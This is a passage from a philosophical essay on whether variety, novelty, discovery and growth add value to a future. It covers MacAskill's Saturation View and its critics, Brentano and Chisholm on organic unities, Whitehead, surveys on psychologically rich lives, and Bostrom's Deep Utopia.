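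The total view includes both principles, but rejecting it would not be enough to avoid the conclusion. Forethought points out in its summary of the theory that people who care about average wellbeing should also prefer Homogeneity, and so should egalitarians, because a world of copies is perfectly equal. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem. It has had little practical importance so far, because nobody could copy people and because governments that enforced uniformity usually made their citizens worse off. A civilisation with digital minds could look for the mind that has the most wellbeing per unit of energy and copy it until the energy ran out.

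MacAskill rejects both principles but keeps versions of them that apply when everyone's kind of life stays the same. He can therefore agree that the world improves when the sailor and the composer become better off. But he denies that a world of three botanists is as good as a world of a sailor, a composer and a botanist who are all equally well off.

### A thousand Virgils

The idea that a world is better for being full of different kinds of things is very old. Philosophers often used it to explain why a perfect God would make so many kinds of creature and not just the best kind. Strickland's *Leibniz Reinterpreted* (2006) traces this doctrine, known as plenitude, to Plato's *Timaeus*, in which a god without jealousy makes a copy of every possible kind of thing. Aquinas argued that no single finite nature could represent God's goodness as well as many different ones. Leibniz wrote that Midas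 was less rich when he had only gold, and that it would be a kind of poverty "to have a thousand well-bound Virgils in one's library".

Leibniz's thousand copies of Virgil are a waste in one library because a reader needs only one, but they wouldn't be wasted if a thousand readers owned one each. Homogeneity is more like the second case, since every copy of the botanist has just one life and enjoys all of it. Leibniz's example is most convincing if somebody can survey the whole collection, as God could in his theology, but MacAskill needs variety to matter even if nobody can. MacAskill also wants a variety of excellent lives, whereas Plotinus, who developed Plato's idea, thought a varied universe had to contain inferior things as well as superior ones.

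### A map of possible experiences

To turn the intuition into a theory, MacAskill imagines a map of every possible type of experience, with similar types close together. Two experiences might differ in type because one is visual and the other musical, or one is cosy and the other full of awe. An experience's place on the map does not depend on how good it is.

He compares the map to a colour wheel lit by tiny lamps. Each good experience sends current to the lamp above its own type and to the lamps nearby, and a better experience sends more. Extra current makes a lamp brighter, but by less and less, and there is a level of brightness that no lamp can reach. Bad experiences work in the same way, with their own separate brightness. If I⁺ and I⁻ are the currents from good and bad experiences at a point, and φ is the function that turns current into brightness, the value of a world is

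V = Σ φ(I⁺) − Σ φ(I⁻)

where the sums cover every point on the map. (The full theory uses integrals and allows some regions to count for more than others.)

MacAskill's simplest example has nine types in a three-by-three grid and uses φ(x) = x/(x + 1). A current of 1 gives a brightness of 0.5, a current of 3 gives 0.75, and brightness approaches 1 as the current grows but never reaches it. The central type is for experiences that are barely good or barely bad, which light only their own square. Any other experience divides its wellbeing equally among its own square and every adjacent square, including diagonal ones. A type in the middle of a side can light six squares and one in a corner only four, so the total brightness of a uniform world is always below 6. A varied world can light all nine squares, and its total can approach 9.

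The table compares a uniform world, filled with copies of a type in the middle of a side, with a world that divides the same wellbeing equally among the eight outer types:

| Total wellbeing | Value of the uniform world | Value of the varied world |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
| 60 | 5.45 | 7.71 |
| 600 | 5.94 | 8.85 |

As the total wellbeing to distribute grows, variety goes from making almost no difference to mattering more than anything else. A varied world with a total wellbeing of 20 is worth about 6.04, more than a uniform world of any size.

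A realistic map would have at least trillions of trillions of types, and MacAskill thinks each experience would light only a tiny part of it. He also suggests a curve that stays almost straight for a long time, so that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to reach half the maximum brightness. In ordinary circumstances, the theory would then give nearly the same answers as the total view. One reader of Forethought's newsletter, who has an identical twin and has led a very similar life, asked whether this meant he had less moral worth than other people. On this version of the theory, the difference would be far too small to matter.

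The Saturation View differs from Unification, on which an exact copy of a life adds no value, but a copy with a different wall colour in the background adds as much as the original. MacAskill tried to build his theory on Unification but disliked the result, because the best future would then be a huge number of almost identical lives with trivial details changed. On the Saturation View, a second copy is worth almost as much as the first life, whether or not the wall is different. After enough copies, another one adds very little, even with a new wall colour, because it is so similar to the lives that already exist.

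MacAskill gives the rule for discounting similar lives that Adrian Kent thought we would need, but he doesn't say how to measure their similarity. He says we can treat the map of how similar lives are, for now, as a mathematical structure that gives the verdicts he wants. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that if a theorist draws a map to fit his intuitions, the map will just reproduce them. That is a good reason not to treat the theory as independent evidence that variety matters. But the objection doesn't affect MacAskill's other use of the theory, which is to show that people can value variety consistently.

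### What the ceiling is for

MacAskill thinks one point in favour of valuing variety is that it helps with other problems, the best known of which is Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, twenty trillion lives worth 0.1 each are better than ten billion wonderful lives worth 100 each, because they total two trillion rather than one trillion. Parfit imagined the barely good lives as containing little but muzak and potatoes. In the nine-type example, barely good experiences can light only the central square, so they are worth less than 1 in total, however many there are.

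This works only if barely good experiences cover a small part of the map. Paolo Lammens, commenting on Forethought's announcement, called this assumption arbitrary because dull lives might be as varied as wonderful ones. MacAskill answers that some experiences, such as a flash of creative insight, don't come in a barely pleasant form. He adds that we may draw the map to count only variety worth having, which amounts to assuming the result.

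This solution has another gap. A life can contain great joy and great misery that almost cancel out, and such lives could light a large part of the map. A later comment on Forethought's announcement argues that there may be no limit to how many different lives like this are possible. MacAskill accepts that enough of them could be better than a smaller number of wonderful lives, and doesn't find this repugnant. He could avoid this conclusion by placing whole lives on the map instead of experiences. But then we might have to help people with unusual lives before people with common ones, even if those with common lives were worse off and we could do more for them.

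The ceiling also limits how much we should gamble. On the total view, a tiny chance of a large enough paradise is better than a guaranteed excellent world. In the nine-type example, no world is worth more than 9, so a guaranteed world worth 3 is better than any gamble that has less than a one-in-three chance of success and yields nothing if it fails.

A preference for variety does not by itself require a ceiling. One newsletter reader suggested a logarithm, which also rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit. With a logarithm, Variety would still be better than a uniform world with the same total wellbeing, but a uniform world with enough extra copies would overtake it, and the problem with gambling would return. MacAskill defends the ceiling partly by arguing that no number of copies of one life could be better than some varied worlds, but someone could share his preference for Variety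 and still doubt that.

### From one life to a whole world

MacAskill's most important argument starts from the preference for a life of many wonderful experiences over one that endlessly repeats the best of them. He extends this to a whole world with a test he credits to C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare, in which we judge a world by asking how good it would be to live every life in it. If you would rather be a sailor, a composer and a botanist in turn than the same botanist three times, you should prefer Variety.

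The answer may depend on what you would remember. If you remembered being the botanist, living that life again would differ from the first time, so you would not experience Homogeneity as its people do. If you forgot, every life would be as fresh as the first. A reader of Forethought's replies to critics imagined choosing between an amazing experience and a slightly less amazing one, with no memory of having had either, and said he would always take the better one.

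Another reader objected that we judge lives as wholes but don't judge worlds that way. Chappell argues that the significance of having a child may depend on whether a person has already had one. That is plausible within a life, but it would be strange to say that having a child matters less to a woman because her neighbour has three. Similarly, many people want to stay with one partner for life, but they don't conclude that the world would be better if everyone's marriage were the same.

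MacAskill also asks readers to imagine a moment of love or insight far more wonderful than anything anyone has ever felt. Another moment takes the same resources to produce and is very slightly better, so the world consists almost entirely of repetitions of the better one, and nobody ever experiences the first. He thinks this would be a tremendous loss. A commenter called JKM replaced both moments with tortures. Few people would think that the world had missed something because nobody ever suffered the slightly milder torture. JKM suspects that variety seems good in itself only because we have so often enjoyed it.

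Lammens argues that MacAskill counts variety twice. The people in Homogeneity are at least as well off as those in Variety, so any boredom they feel is already counted. He thinks we prefer Variety because we don't really believe they are as well off, and that the preference disappears once we do. The same point applied to the settled towns, whose score already included the value of novelty. MacAskill admits that variety has practical uses, but says that Homogeneity still seems worse to him, which will not persuade anyone who no longer has that intuition.

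Cosmos Institute values variety for a different reason. Following Wilhelm von Humboldt and John Stuart Mill, it argues that people learn which lives are worth living by trying different ones. This is a reason for a society to protect its sailors and composers while it is still learning. It would not be a reason to prefer Variety once everybody knew that the botanist's life was best, but the Institute would deny that a theorist could ever know that in advance.

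### A benefit to nobody

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on population ethics, thinks it is obvious that Homogeneity is better. Turning it into Variety would make the universe more varied, but it would also make somebody's life worse without making anyone else's better. He cites Bostrom's remark in *Deep Utopia* that what matters about a utopia is how good it is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

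In Forethought's replies to critics, MacAskill answers that he is making a claim about the pattern of value in the world, not about what benefits each person. If only benefits to people can make a world better, then art, knowledge and nature have no value apart from what they do for us. He also returns to the example of one person's life. Someone who chooses many wonderful experiences over repetitions of the best one makes some moments worse, but we wouldn't take a complaint on behalf of those moments seriously, because the life as a whole is richer.

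Thornley has a good answer to this comparison. If I give up a slightly better Tuesday for a richer life, I have that richer life, but nobody has the richer world that results when a copy of the botanist becomes a slightly less happy sailor. MacAskill suggests that, morally speaking, we might all be living one life, but he calls this a poetic way of putting it and does not want to rely on it too heavily. Without it, his case rests on the claim about patterns. Someone who already believes that an undiscovered forest makes the world better will find that claim easier to accept than Thornley does.

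Other critics doubt that Homogeneity is possible as MacAskill describes it. A reader of Forethought's newsletter pointed out that the best-off person in Variety probably has friends who are not like her. These friends don't exist in a world that contains only copies of her, so the copies' friendships with them would be illusions. If real friendship is part of wellbeing, the copies are worse off than she is. If they knew the truth and made friends with each other instead, their lives would differ from hers.

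The engineer could avoid this by copying whole communities, building a million identical settled towns, each with real friendships between people who differ. One of MacAskill's readers said that copying an improved Earth over and over did not seem obviously worse than a more varied world. So this reader objected mostly to loneliness and deception rather than to copying itself. Anyone who still objects to the identical towns must value variety for some other reason.

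A reader called Vitalik worried that the theory could favor inequality. Suppose a billion people have similar, equally good lives, and there are some resources to spare. Making one person a wealthy tycoon would add a new kind of life, so under the theory it might be best to give that person all the spare resources. MacAskill agrees that this can happen, but says that extra wellbeing does not make a life a new type, so the tycoon would have to live in a meaningfully different way. If variety stays the same, inequality never makes the world better. He compares this to valuing art, which might also lead someone to prefer an unequal world with great paintings to an equal world with none.

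MacAskill says his theory probably won't persuade readers very much if they simply prefer Homogeneity. He asks them to reconsider the single life and the problems of the total view. Thornley could accept that those problems are serious and still look for a solution that doesn't make anyone worse off for the sake of a pattern.

### Varied torture and crowded universes

If variety makes good things better, it may make bad things worse. In what MacAskill calls Diverse Hell, Satan gives every victim a different torture. Uniform Hell has the same number of victims, all copies of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell. MacAskill leans towards thinking Diverse Hell is worse, but he is less sure of this than of Variety. Traditional depictions of hell only partly support his view. Dante's hell has many different punishments, but mostly to fit different sins, and the monotony of Sisyphus's task is part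 of what makes it frightening.

The more serious problem is that on a theory which treats good and bad alike, each additional unit of suffering matters less as suffering accumulates. In the nine-type example, 600 units of suffering of one type, in the middle of a side, are worth about −5.94, and 1,200 units about −5.97. Doubling the suffering lowers the total value by only 0.03. One unit of joy of a corner type that nobody has ever felt adds 0.8, so the theory implies that it would be right to inflict the other 600 units if that were the only way to produce that joy. Tobias Häberli, another commenter on the announcement, stresses the perspective of a victim, whose pain is no less bad because others have suffered in the same way.

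MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his theory. If he put no limit on the badness of suffering, we would have to give up a near-certain utopia to avoid a minuscule chance of a large enough hell. He also argues that any theory with a limit has similar trouble if we maximise expected value. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or to contain an enormous amount of suffering. An action would add one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If the existing suffering is close enough to the limit, any such theory implies that we should take the action.

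He suggests that his followers could treat all bad experiences as a single type, so that Diverse Hell would be no worse than Uniform Hell. But if the badness of that type still had a ceiling, extra suffering would count for little in more cases, because even a completely new kind of torture would add little badness once there was enough suffering of other kinds. The better defence is that a nearly straight curve would confine the problem to worlds with astronomical numbers of near-copies, where we might trust our intuitions less. Häberli replies that the Repugnant Conclusion also depends on astronomical numbers, so MacAskill can't use it against the total view and then dismiss cases with such numbers when they count against his own view.

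Good experiences can also lose their value because of what exists elsewhere. If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every possible type of experience already has endless examples and contributes as much value as it can. In that case, nothing we do changes the value of the world. MacAskill admits that we may live in such a universe. He could accept this result, but he leans towards using hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so that one more good experience still adds an infinitely small amount of value.

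The total view has trouble here too, since adding a finite amount to an infinite total leaves the total unchanged. But as a reader of Forethought's replies pointed out, someone who thinks value is separable can at least call a local change good, whatever is happening in other galaxies. A follower of MacAskill could act as though the universe were not yet full, because only then would her choices make more than an infinitely small difference. This would tell her what to do, but if the universe turned out to be full, she would still have to say that saving a child from drowning had added almost nothing to its value, which I find very hard to believe.

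### A full map with nothing new

On the Saturation View, it makes no difference when or where experiences happen. MacAskill sees this as an advantage over theories of infinite value on which we could improve a world by moving its planets slightly closer together. But it also means that a civilisation that spends a billion years discovering new ways to live is no better than one that runs all the same lives at once in its first century. If those lives included most of the possible kinds of valuable experience, the quicker civilisation could repeat them for the rest of time, or even end, and lose very little.

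Leibniz's universe was similar in this respect. According to Strickland, Leibniz believed that God created as many things as possible in a single act, and that every animal that would ever live had existed in miniature since the beginning, so no new creatures were added later.

MacAskill lists surprise among the qualities that distinguish one type of experience from another, so people in the best possible world would sometimes feel surprised. But if experiences are the units of value, as he proposes by default, the feeling would be enough, even if nothing unplanned ever happened. Planners could write every life in advance, including the moment when a scientist believes she has discovered something nobody knew. They could even leave out surprise and discovery altogether, so that nothing was ever new to anyone, and the world would lack only some of the possible types of experience.

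## Whether novelty, discovery and growth are good in themselves

If the planners of such a world left out every discovery, people who value novelty, discovery or growth for their own sake would say it lacked something besides a few types of experience. They have to explain how the order of events, or the mere fact that something is new, can add value beyond that of each event taken separately.

### Wholes and sums

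Most of them rely on an idea from the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, who warned in 1903 that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts (Heathwood 2013, *Organic Unities*). His first example was the awareness of beauty. He thought that a beautiful object nobody sees has little value, and so does awareness by itself, but that awareness of a beautiful object has a great deal. If the object and the awareness are worth 1 each, the two together might be worth 50.

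The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm held that, other things being equal, it is better to combine unlike goods than like ones, a principle he called *bonum variationis*. Suppose that looking at a beautiful painting is worth 10, looking at another exactly like it is also worth 10, and listening to a piece of music is worth 9. The two paintings add up to 20, and one painting and the music add up to 19. If the variety in the second pair is worth another 3, its total rises to 22 and it is the better pair.

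The second painting is then better than the music when each is considered alone, but worse when each is combined with the first painting. This reversal is impossible under ordinary addition, so anyone who accepts the reversal must give up the view that value is separable. Lemos (2010), in *Chisholm's definition of organic unity*, considers it a merit that Chisholm's definition doesn't use sums.

Chisholm was developing the ethics of Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century philosopher who taught in Vienna. Brentano asked his students to compare a process that goes from good to bad with one that goes from bad to good. He thought it plainly correct to prefer the one that improves, even if both contain the same sum of goods, a principle known as *bonum progressionis*. For example, the sequences 2, 4, 6, 8 and 8, 6, 4, 2 both add up to 20. If each unit of improvement adds a quarter of a unit of value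 and each unit of decline subtracts a quarter, the rising sequence is worth 21.5 and the falling one 18.5.

Neither principle requires novelty. Someone could climb from 2 to 8 through pleasures people have known for centuries, and could know both the painting and the music by heart.

Heathwood mentions that critics attribute both preferences to the useful effects of variety and rising fortunes. The figures above are supposed to include those effects already, but it is hard to imagine a life that keeps improving without imagining the hope that goes with it.

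Even if Brentano was right, his principle gives little support to an open-ended future if there is a ceiling on how good things can get. A society that climbed from 0 to a ceiling of 100 would earn a one-time bonus of 25. It could crash and climb again, but it would lose as much in the fall as it gained in the recovery. After a million centuries at 100, the bonus would be a tiny share of the total. Growth is a lasting source of value only if it can go on without limit. Brentano believed it could, for religious reasons. According to Dewalque (2019), in *Brentano's Case for Optimism*, Brentano thought God's creation was unfinished and certain to pass every finite degree of perfection.

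### Uphill lives

Philosophers have mostly debated Brentano's principle as it applies to single lives. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), David Velleman compares two lives with the same total of momentary wellbeing. One begins in deprivation and ends in a contented retirement, while the other begins blissfully and ends in misery. He expects most people to think the improving life is better.

Velleman attributes the difference to the story that connects a life's good times with its bad ones, not to the slope itself. He suspects that a politician offered ten years of success, either in his thirties or in his fifties, wouldn't mind which he got if he were told nothing else. The politician would mind if he learned that the later success would result from a long struggle, or that the earlier one would come just before a collapse. After years of toil, a politician who wins an election may be no happier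 than one who wins the lottery and retires, but only the election shows that the toil was a good investment.

The preference for late success is weaker in some cases. In *The Trajectory of a Life*, Cahn and Vitrano (2025) point out that nearly all professional athletes become famous early and that their later accomplishments are minor by comparison. Few people would advise a gifted sprinter to start late to avoid an early peak.

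Fletcher, in *All's Well That Ends Well*, raises a problem both for views that value a life's story and for views that value its upward slope. Parents expecting a child can live in Nice Town or Underwhelming Town. The child's adulthood will be equally good either way, but childhood will be slightly worse in Underwhelming Town, so a life that starts there will improve. If improvement is good in itself, the parents have some reason to move there, but Fletcher thinks they have none. On the same view, the founders of the settled towns would have some reason to make their society's first century miserable so that later centuries would be an improvement.

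Fletcher discusses a way out suggested by Joshua Glasgow, who thinks gains are good and losses bad in themselves. Glasgow suggested that the value of a slope may always be smaller than the difference in wellbeing between its last moment and its first. In the example of 2, 4, 6, 8, lowering the first number to 1 loses one unit and adds only a quarter for the steeper climb. Fletcher finds it suspiciously convenient that the loss should always be larger. Whether the loss is larger also depends on how long the bad beginning lasts. If each number stands for a year and the founders lower the level by 1 for only the first week, they lose about 0.02 and still gain the quarter. To rule out every such trade, the bonus for a steeper climb would have to be zero.

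A defender of slopes could avoid this by looking at the trend across all the years, which means counting later years for more. If the four numbers are multiplied by 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, for example, the rising sequence is worth 22 and the falling one 18, but extra misery is still a loss whenever it comes. Fletcher defends something similar for the end of a life. If two strangers are in equal pain and you have one dose of painkiller, he thinks you have some extra reason to give it to the one who is dying. This weighting is harder to accept for a history, because a headache in the first period would matter only about half as much as the same headache in the last. Ramsey refused to discount people's enjoyment because they lived later, and there seems to be no better reason to discount it because they lived earlier.

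Velleman says that when someone learns from a misfortune, it no longer mars the story of her life as it did before. If redeeming a misfortune in this way only removes a blemish, the result is at best as good as having had no misfortune, and nobody has a reason to create one. A society that was excellent from the start would then lose nothing by never having struggled, and the argument for growth would be much weaker.

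### Uphill histories

Moving from lives to civilisations raises a further difficulty. In an uphill life, the same person suffers early and benefits later, but the people in a civilisation's failed experiment may die long before anyone benefits from it. Dewalque reports that Georg Katkov, a later member of Brentano's school, restricted *bonum progressionis* to individuals for a related reason. He thought goodness in one being could not make up for badness in another.

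Velleman assumes that a cow cannot think of itself as lasting through time, and so cannot care about the course of its life. He concludes that its good moments don't add up to a good life for the cow, because nothing can be good in itself for a creature that is unable to care about it. A civilisation has no point of view from which to care about its own history, although its members can care about it. Some people, for example, are proud that earlier generations abolished slavery or wiped out smallpox. Progress might be good for these people, but it would not follow that it was good for the civilisation.

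*The Significance of a Life's Shape* (Dorsey, 2015) examines which features of a life make its shape matter. As Fletcher explains, Dorsey holds that later events can change how good an earlier moment was for someone. On this view, O. J. Simpson's college football award was worth less to him because of his later downfall. If this can happen across generations, an inventor who died thinking she had failed may have lived a better life than she knew, because others built on her work. This would partly answer the worry that the people in the restless civilisation's failed experiments are merely useful to others. That answer is plausible for the inventor, who cared about the project, but much less so for a child who went hungry in a commune her parents had joined.

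Anyone who thinks the shape of history doesn't matter can measure history's value by adding up its value at each moment. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* takes this approach and considers a civilisation whose own progress causes its end. Jumping ahead by a year would bring the end a year closer, so people would reach the later stages sooner but lose a year of life at the present level. The essay compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

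### Whitehead on repeating perfection

In *Adventures of Ideas* (1933), the English mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead argued that a civilisation declines unless it looks for new kinds of perfection. He thought nobody could sustain a perfect condition by repeating it, because people who only repeat it lose the intensity of those who first achieved it. His main example was ancient Greece, whose art, he thought, lost its vitality once people preferred learned imitation to adventure.

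Whitehead had given another example in *Process and Reality* (1929). After Europe covered itself with Gothic buildings, he wrote, generations of Europeans grew tired of them and seemed to lose all sense of their beauty. He concluded that order is not enough, and that we need "order entering upon novelty".

Whitehead's metaphysics gave him three reasons to expect this. First, he believed that the world consists of brief events, which he called actual occasions. Each takes in the occasions before it, combines them into a new unity of feeling, and perishes, so a perfect condition would have to be remade at every moment. Second, each occasion is finite, and realising one possibility excludes others, so it always lacks some perfection. Third, he thought that an occasion's value lies in the intensity of its feeling, which depends on contrast, including the contrast between what it inherits and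 what it adds. An occasion that merely repeats the past adds little, so its feeling is weaker.

Constant remaking does not by itself require anything new. A candle flame burns different wax every second but can keep the same shape for an hour, and Whitehead himself held that a stone endures because successive occasions repeat the same pattern. The point about exclusion is close to Berlin's claim that some goods rule out others, and it too allows for a society that no other surpasses.

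Whitehead's case therefore depends on the claim that repeated feelings weaken, and Gothic architecture is an awkward example. Europeans eventually came to love it again, and the Victorians used it for railway hotels and the Houses of Parliament. If a taste recovers after a rest, a civilisation could rotate through a dozen styles for ever. Whitehead also observes in *Process and Reality* that skill demands repetition, although the training that produces skill often stifles imagination.

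If Whitehead was right that every repeated perfection fades, the settled towns would not be a stable optimum, because their people could not stay in the condition that made the towns the best. A good future would need novelty, but only as a way to keep experience intense. A mind whose experience stayed just as intense without novelty would not need it, although Whitehead would deny that such a mind is possible.

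### What has to be new, and to whom

People who say that novelty is valuable in itself might mean that being new to the world is good, that being new to a mind is good, or that discovery is a worthwhile achievement. These usually occur together, but they can occur separately.

| Case | New to the world | New to a mind | An achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crystal of a new shape forms where nobody will ever see it | Yes | No | No |
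| A mathematician proves a lost theorem and thinks it is new | No | Yes | Yes |
| A student reads the proof in a textbook | No | Yes | No |
| A man sees his favourite film after someone wipes his memory of it | No | Yes | No |

Only someone who values newness to the world for its own sake can say that the crystal's new shape makes the universe better. Moore thought an unseen beautiful object had a little value, but only because of its beauty, and a crystal of a common shape might be just as beautiful. If newness alone were good, we could improve the universe by shuffling cards. There are about 8 × 10⁶⁷ ways to order a pack of 52, so a thorough shuffle almost certainly produces an order that no pack has been in before, yet hardly anyone thinks this makes the universe better. A more careful view is that newness adds value only to things that are already good, much as variety does on Chisholm's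 principle. The hidden crystal supports this view only if its shape is good as well as new.

Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem that somebody proved two thousand years ago, on a clay tablet that crumbled before anyone else read it. Her proof is as hard and as clever as if it were the first, and she has the same moment of understanding. If we admire her just as much after learning about the tablet, we value discovery as an achievement even when it isn't a first. If we think she achieved more than a student who reads the same proof in a textbook, we must value something besides learning what is new to us, because the theorem is equally new to both of them.

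The best case for valuing things that are new to a person, even if they aren't new to the world, is that many people wish they could see a favourite film again for the first time, and don't care that millions of others have seen it. But if this kind of newness were all we wanted, erasing memories would be as good as finding new things, and easier. A scientist who kept forgetting one great discovery, and worked just as hard each time to make it again, would then lack nothing. People who find her life disappointing may think it lacks growth, since she never builds on anything she learns. They may also simply dislike how much memory she loses, whereas forgetting a film is a small loss.

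Mountaineering has a real version of the mathematician's case. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the top of Everest in 1953. George Mallory and Andrew Irvine had disappeared high on the mountain in 1924, and nobody knows whether they reached the summit first. If somebody proved they had, Hillary and Tenzing would lose a record, but their climb would still have been just as dangerous and the view just as new to them. Later climbers who follow fixed ropes to the summit have achieved less, but mainly because the climb is easier and they know it can be done.

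Original statements of ideas lead to a similar result. Charles Darwin had worked out natural selection by the early 1840s but hadn't published it when Alfred Russel Wallace thought of it independently in 1858. Wallace made a discovery even though Darwin had made it first, whereas a student who copied out Wallace's essay would discover nothing. Both men differ from the student because they discovered the idea independently, and being first seems to add at most a little value.

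In Forethought's paper on the Saturation View, MacAskill says that art, species and accomplishments seem to get special value from being realised at all. This is different from valuing what comes first. Conservationists, for example, work hard to save the last members of a species, and few people think the first panda mattered more than a panda alive today. People who care about species want each kind to exist, which is a reason for variety.

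Being first also differs from being unique. Bradford, in *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*, notes that uniqueness appears to make things like rare stamps more valuable, but that this is in tension with the idea that we have some reason to promote what is good. If a violin is better for being the only one of its kind, making another that sounds just as wonderful reduces the value of the original. A first ascent doesn't have this problem, because it remains the first however many people follow.

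The settled towns could provide most of what these cases give us reason to value. Everything there would be new to each child, and pupils who proved old theorems for themselves would achieve something real. We can be sure the towns would fall short only if it matters that something is new to the world, and that reading has the weakest support. The towns might also fail to offer growth if each generation stopped where its parents had.

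### What people say they want

In *Happiness, Meaning, and Psychological Richness* (2020), Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues asked about 3,700 people whether they would choose a happy, a meaningful or a psychologically rich life if they could have only one. They describe a psychologically rich life as one full of varied and interesting experiences, which often change how a person sees the world. The participants lived in Angola, Germany, India, Japan, Norway, Portugal, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Depending on the country, about 50 to 70% chose a happy life, 14 to 39% a meaningful one, and 7 to 17% a psychologically rich one.

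The researchers also asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they most regretted, and how their lives would have differed without it. About 28% of the Americans and 35% of the Koreans said their lives would have been psychologically richer.

These answers are evidence that some people want richness even when it means less happiness or meaning. But a forced choice records only what people put first, so it shows little about how much everyone else values richness. A person who picks happiness might gladly give up a little of it for a more interesting life. The people who picked richness may also have expected it to make them happy, despite what the question asked them to assume.

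A survey cannot settle whether richness is good for people. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, the answers are fairly direct evidence, at least if people understood the choice. On other theories, people can want things that do them no good and overlook things that would. The survey also did not test whether people value things that are new to the world, rather than just new to them. A traveller can have a rich life by visiting thousand-year-old cities, so even the people who chose richness might be satisfied in a static future if it was varied enough.

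In *The Interesting and the Pleasant* (2023), the philosopher Lorraine Besser, who worked with Oishi on this research, argues that being interesting is a quality of experiences, just as being pleasant is, and that it is good for us in its own right. Her argument doesn't depend on counting preferences. A harrowing novel can be gripping without being enjoyable. If enjoying a warm bath is reason enough to value it, even though the bath isn't interesting, then being gripped by the novel seems to be reason enough to value the novel.

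A hedonist could reply that being gripped is a kind of pleasure, mixed with the distress. But if every experience that people value for itself counts as pleasant, hedonism no longer rules much out. Besser's position is strongest when two experiences are equally pleasant but only one is interesting, because most people would choose the interesting one. Some would choose it for what they might learn, though, and the argument needs at least some people who would choose it just because it is interesting.

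Besser thinks that whether an experience is interesting depends on how a mind engages with the object, not just on the object itself. Novelty, complexity and challenge often produce this engagement, but they are only causes of the good. If an engineer could create the same engagement another way, nothing would have to be new. Peer's two-hundred-thousandth table leg could then be as interesting to him as his first theorem, and in that respect as good for him.

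## What is left to do in a solved world

Peer finds his table legs interesting, but nobody needs them. In the solved world of *Deep Utopia*, nobody would need anyone else's work either, because machines could do it better. Bostrom calls such a world "post-instrumental" and asks what reason people there would have to do anything.

Bostrom starts with shallow redundancy, in which machines do all paid work better and more cheaply than people. Chace, who reviewed Bostrom's book, notes that a few jobs might survive because customers want a conscious being to do them, but only until there are conscious machines. Shallow redundancy doesn't worry Bostrom much. People without jobs could still garden, play sport, learn languages and raise their children, and he thinks a culture that taught them to enjoy leisure could give them good lives.

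Deep redundancy also removes the reasons to garden or learn languages. In his 2024 review of the book, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton mentions tiny robots that would condition people's bodies while they slept and brain editing that would give them new skills without study. Child care is the most disturbing case. According to Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, if a machine nanny were better for children in every way, parents who cared for their children themselves would always be doing some harm.

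A woman who loses her job can still run every morning to keep her heart healthy. If a pill does that better, she may still run because she likes it, but she no longer needs to for her heart. Most of what people do depends on needs of this kind. In *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, an interview by The Cognitive Revolution, Bostrom compares these needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which gives shape to the soft parts inside. He wonders whether people without such needs would become "contented pleasure blobs".

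An open-ended future would have the same problem as a static one. If machines made all the discoveries, people would only be watching their civilisation change.

### Mill, Suits and Yudkowsky

In the autumn of 1826, when John Stuart Mill was twenty and devoted to reforming society, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted came about that instant. He realised that he would not, and his *Autobiography* (1873) describes the months of depression that followed. He also came to worry that if the reformers succeeded and everybody was free and comfortable, the pleasures of life might "cease to be pleasures" without struggle to sustain them.

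Wordsworth's poems helped Mill recover. They gave him a kind of joy that had "no connexion with struggle or imperfection" and that everyone could share. But he also went back to work and spent much of the next forty years campaigning for causes such as votes for women, so he never found out whether the poems alone would have been enough.

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that people who needed nothing would play games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer who only wanted the ball in the hole would carry it there. In Suits's utopia, people can have any object at once and computers hold all knowledge. Someone who builds a house by hand or works out a law of physics there is playing a game, even if it feels like ordinary work, because they have chosen a slow way to get something they could have immediately.

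Suits thought playing games was the ideal way to live, because it is what people would do if they didn't have to do anything. Near the end of the book, however, his Grasshopper worries that people who found out they were only playing games might decide their lives were worthless, and persuade themselves that somebody really needed the houses they were building.

Yudkowsky's essay *High Challenge* (2008) mocks a future in which machines do all the work and people play computer games. Other programs then make the games easier, until everyone stares at a screen showing "YOU WIN". He thinks a long-run purpose has to be good to pursue as well as good to achieve. If a researcher has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer and an alien offers her one for thirty dollars, she should take it, because the patients matter more than her search. Once cancer is cured, though, she needs a new purpose.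 For the ages after that, Yudkowsky wants activities like a race against real rivals, in which runners use their own strength and might lose. This is close to what Suits wanted, but it will disappoint anyone who misses being needed.

### Five rings of defence

Bostrom's own answer is what he calls "five rings of defence", according to The Independent. In his *Book Review*, Scott Alexander treats them as replies to people with increasingly strict ideas about what counts as cheating.

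Bostrom begins with pleasure. He thinks people dismiss it too quickly, and that it "might ultimately be the most important single thing". Pleasure is enough for a hedonist, but anyone who thinks there is something wrong with being fascinated by a blank wall will call it a cheat. Bostrom therefore adds what he calls experience texture, where people take pleasure in beauty, truth or goodness. With better minds, they could appreciate art as far beyond Shakespeare as Shakespeare is beyond a frog. This might have satisfied Mill while he was reading Wordsworth, and it resembles Aquinas's heaven.

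Contemplation will still seem like an evasive answer to people who want to do something. For them, Bostrom proposes activities that are worth doing for their own sake, and artificial purpose, which can make such activities possible. People create artificial purpose by setting themselves a goal that includes a limit on the means, as golfers do when they try to get a ball into a hole using only clubs. People already accept such limits when shortcuts exist. Climbers still walk up Everest, for example, although a helicopter landed on the summit in 2005.

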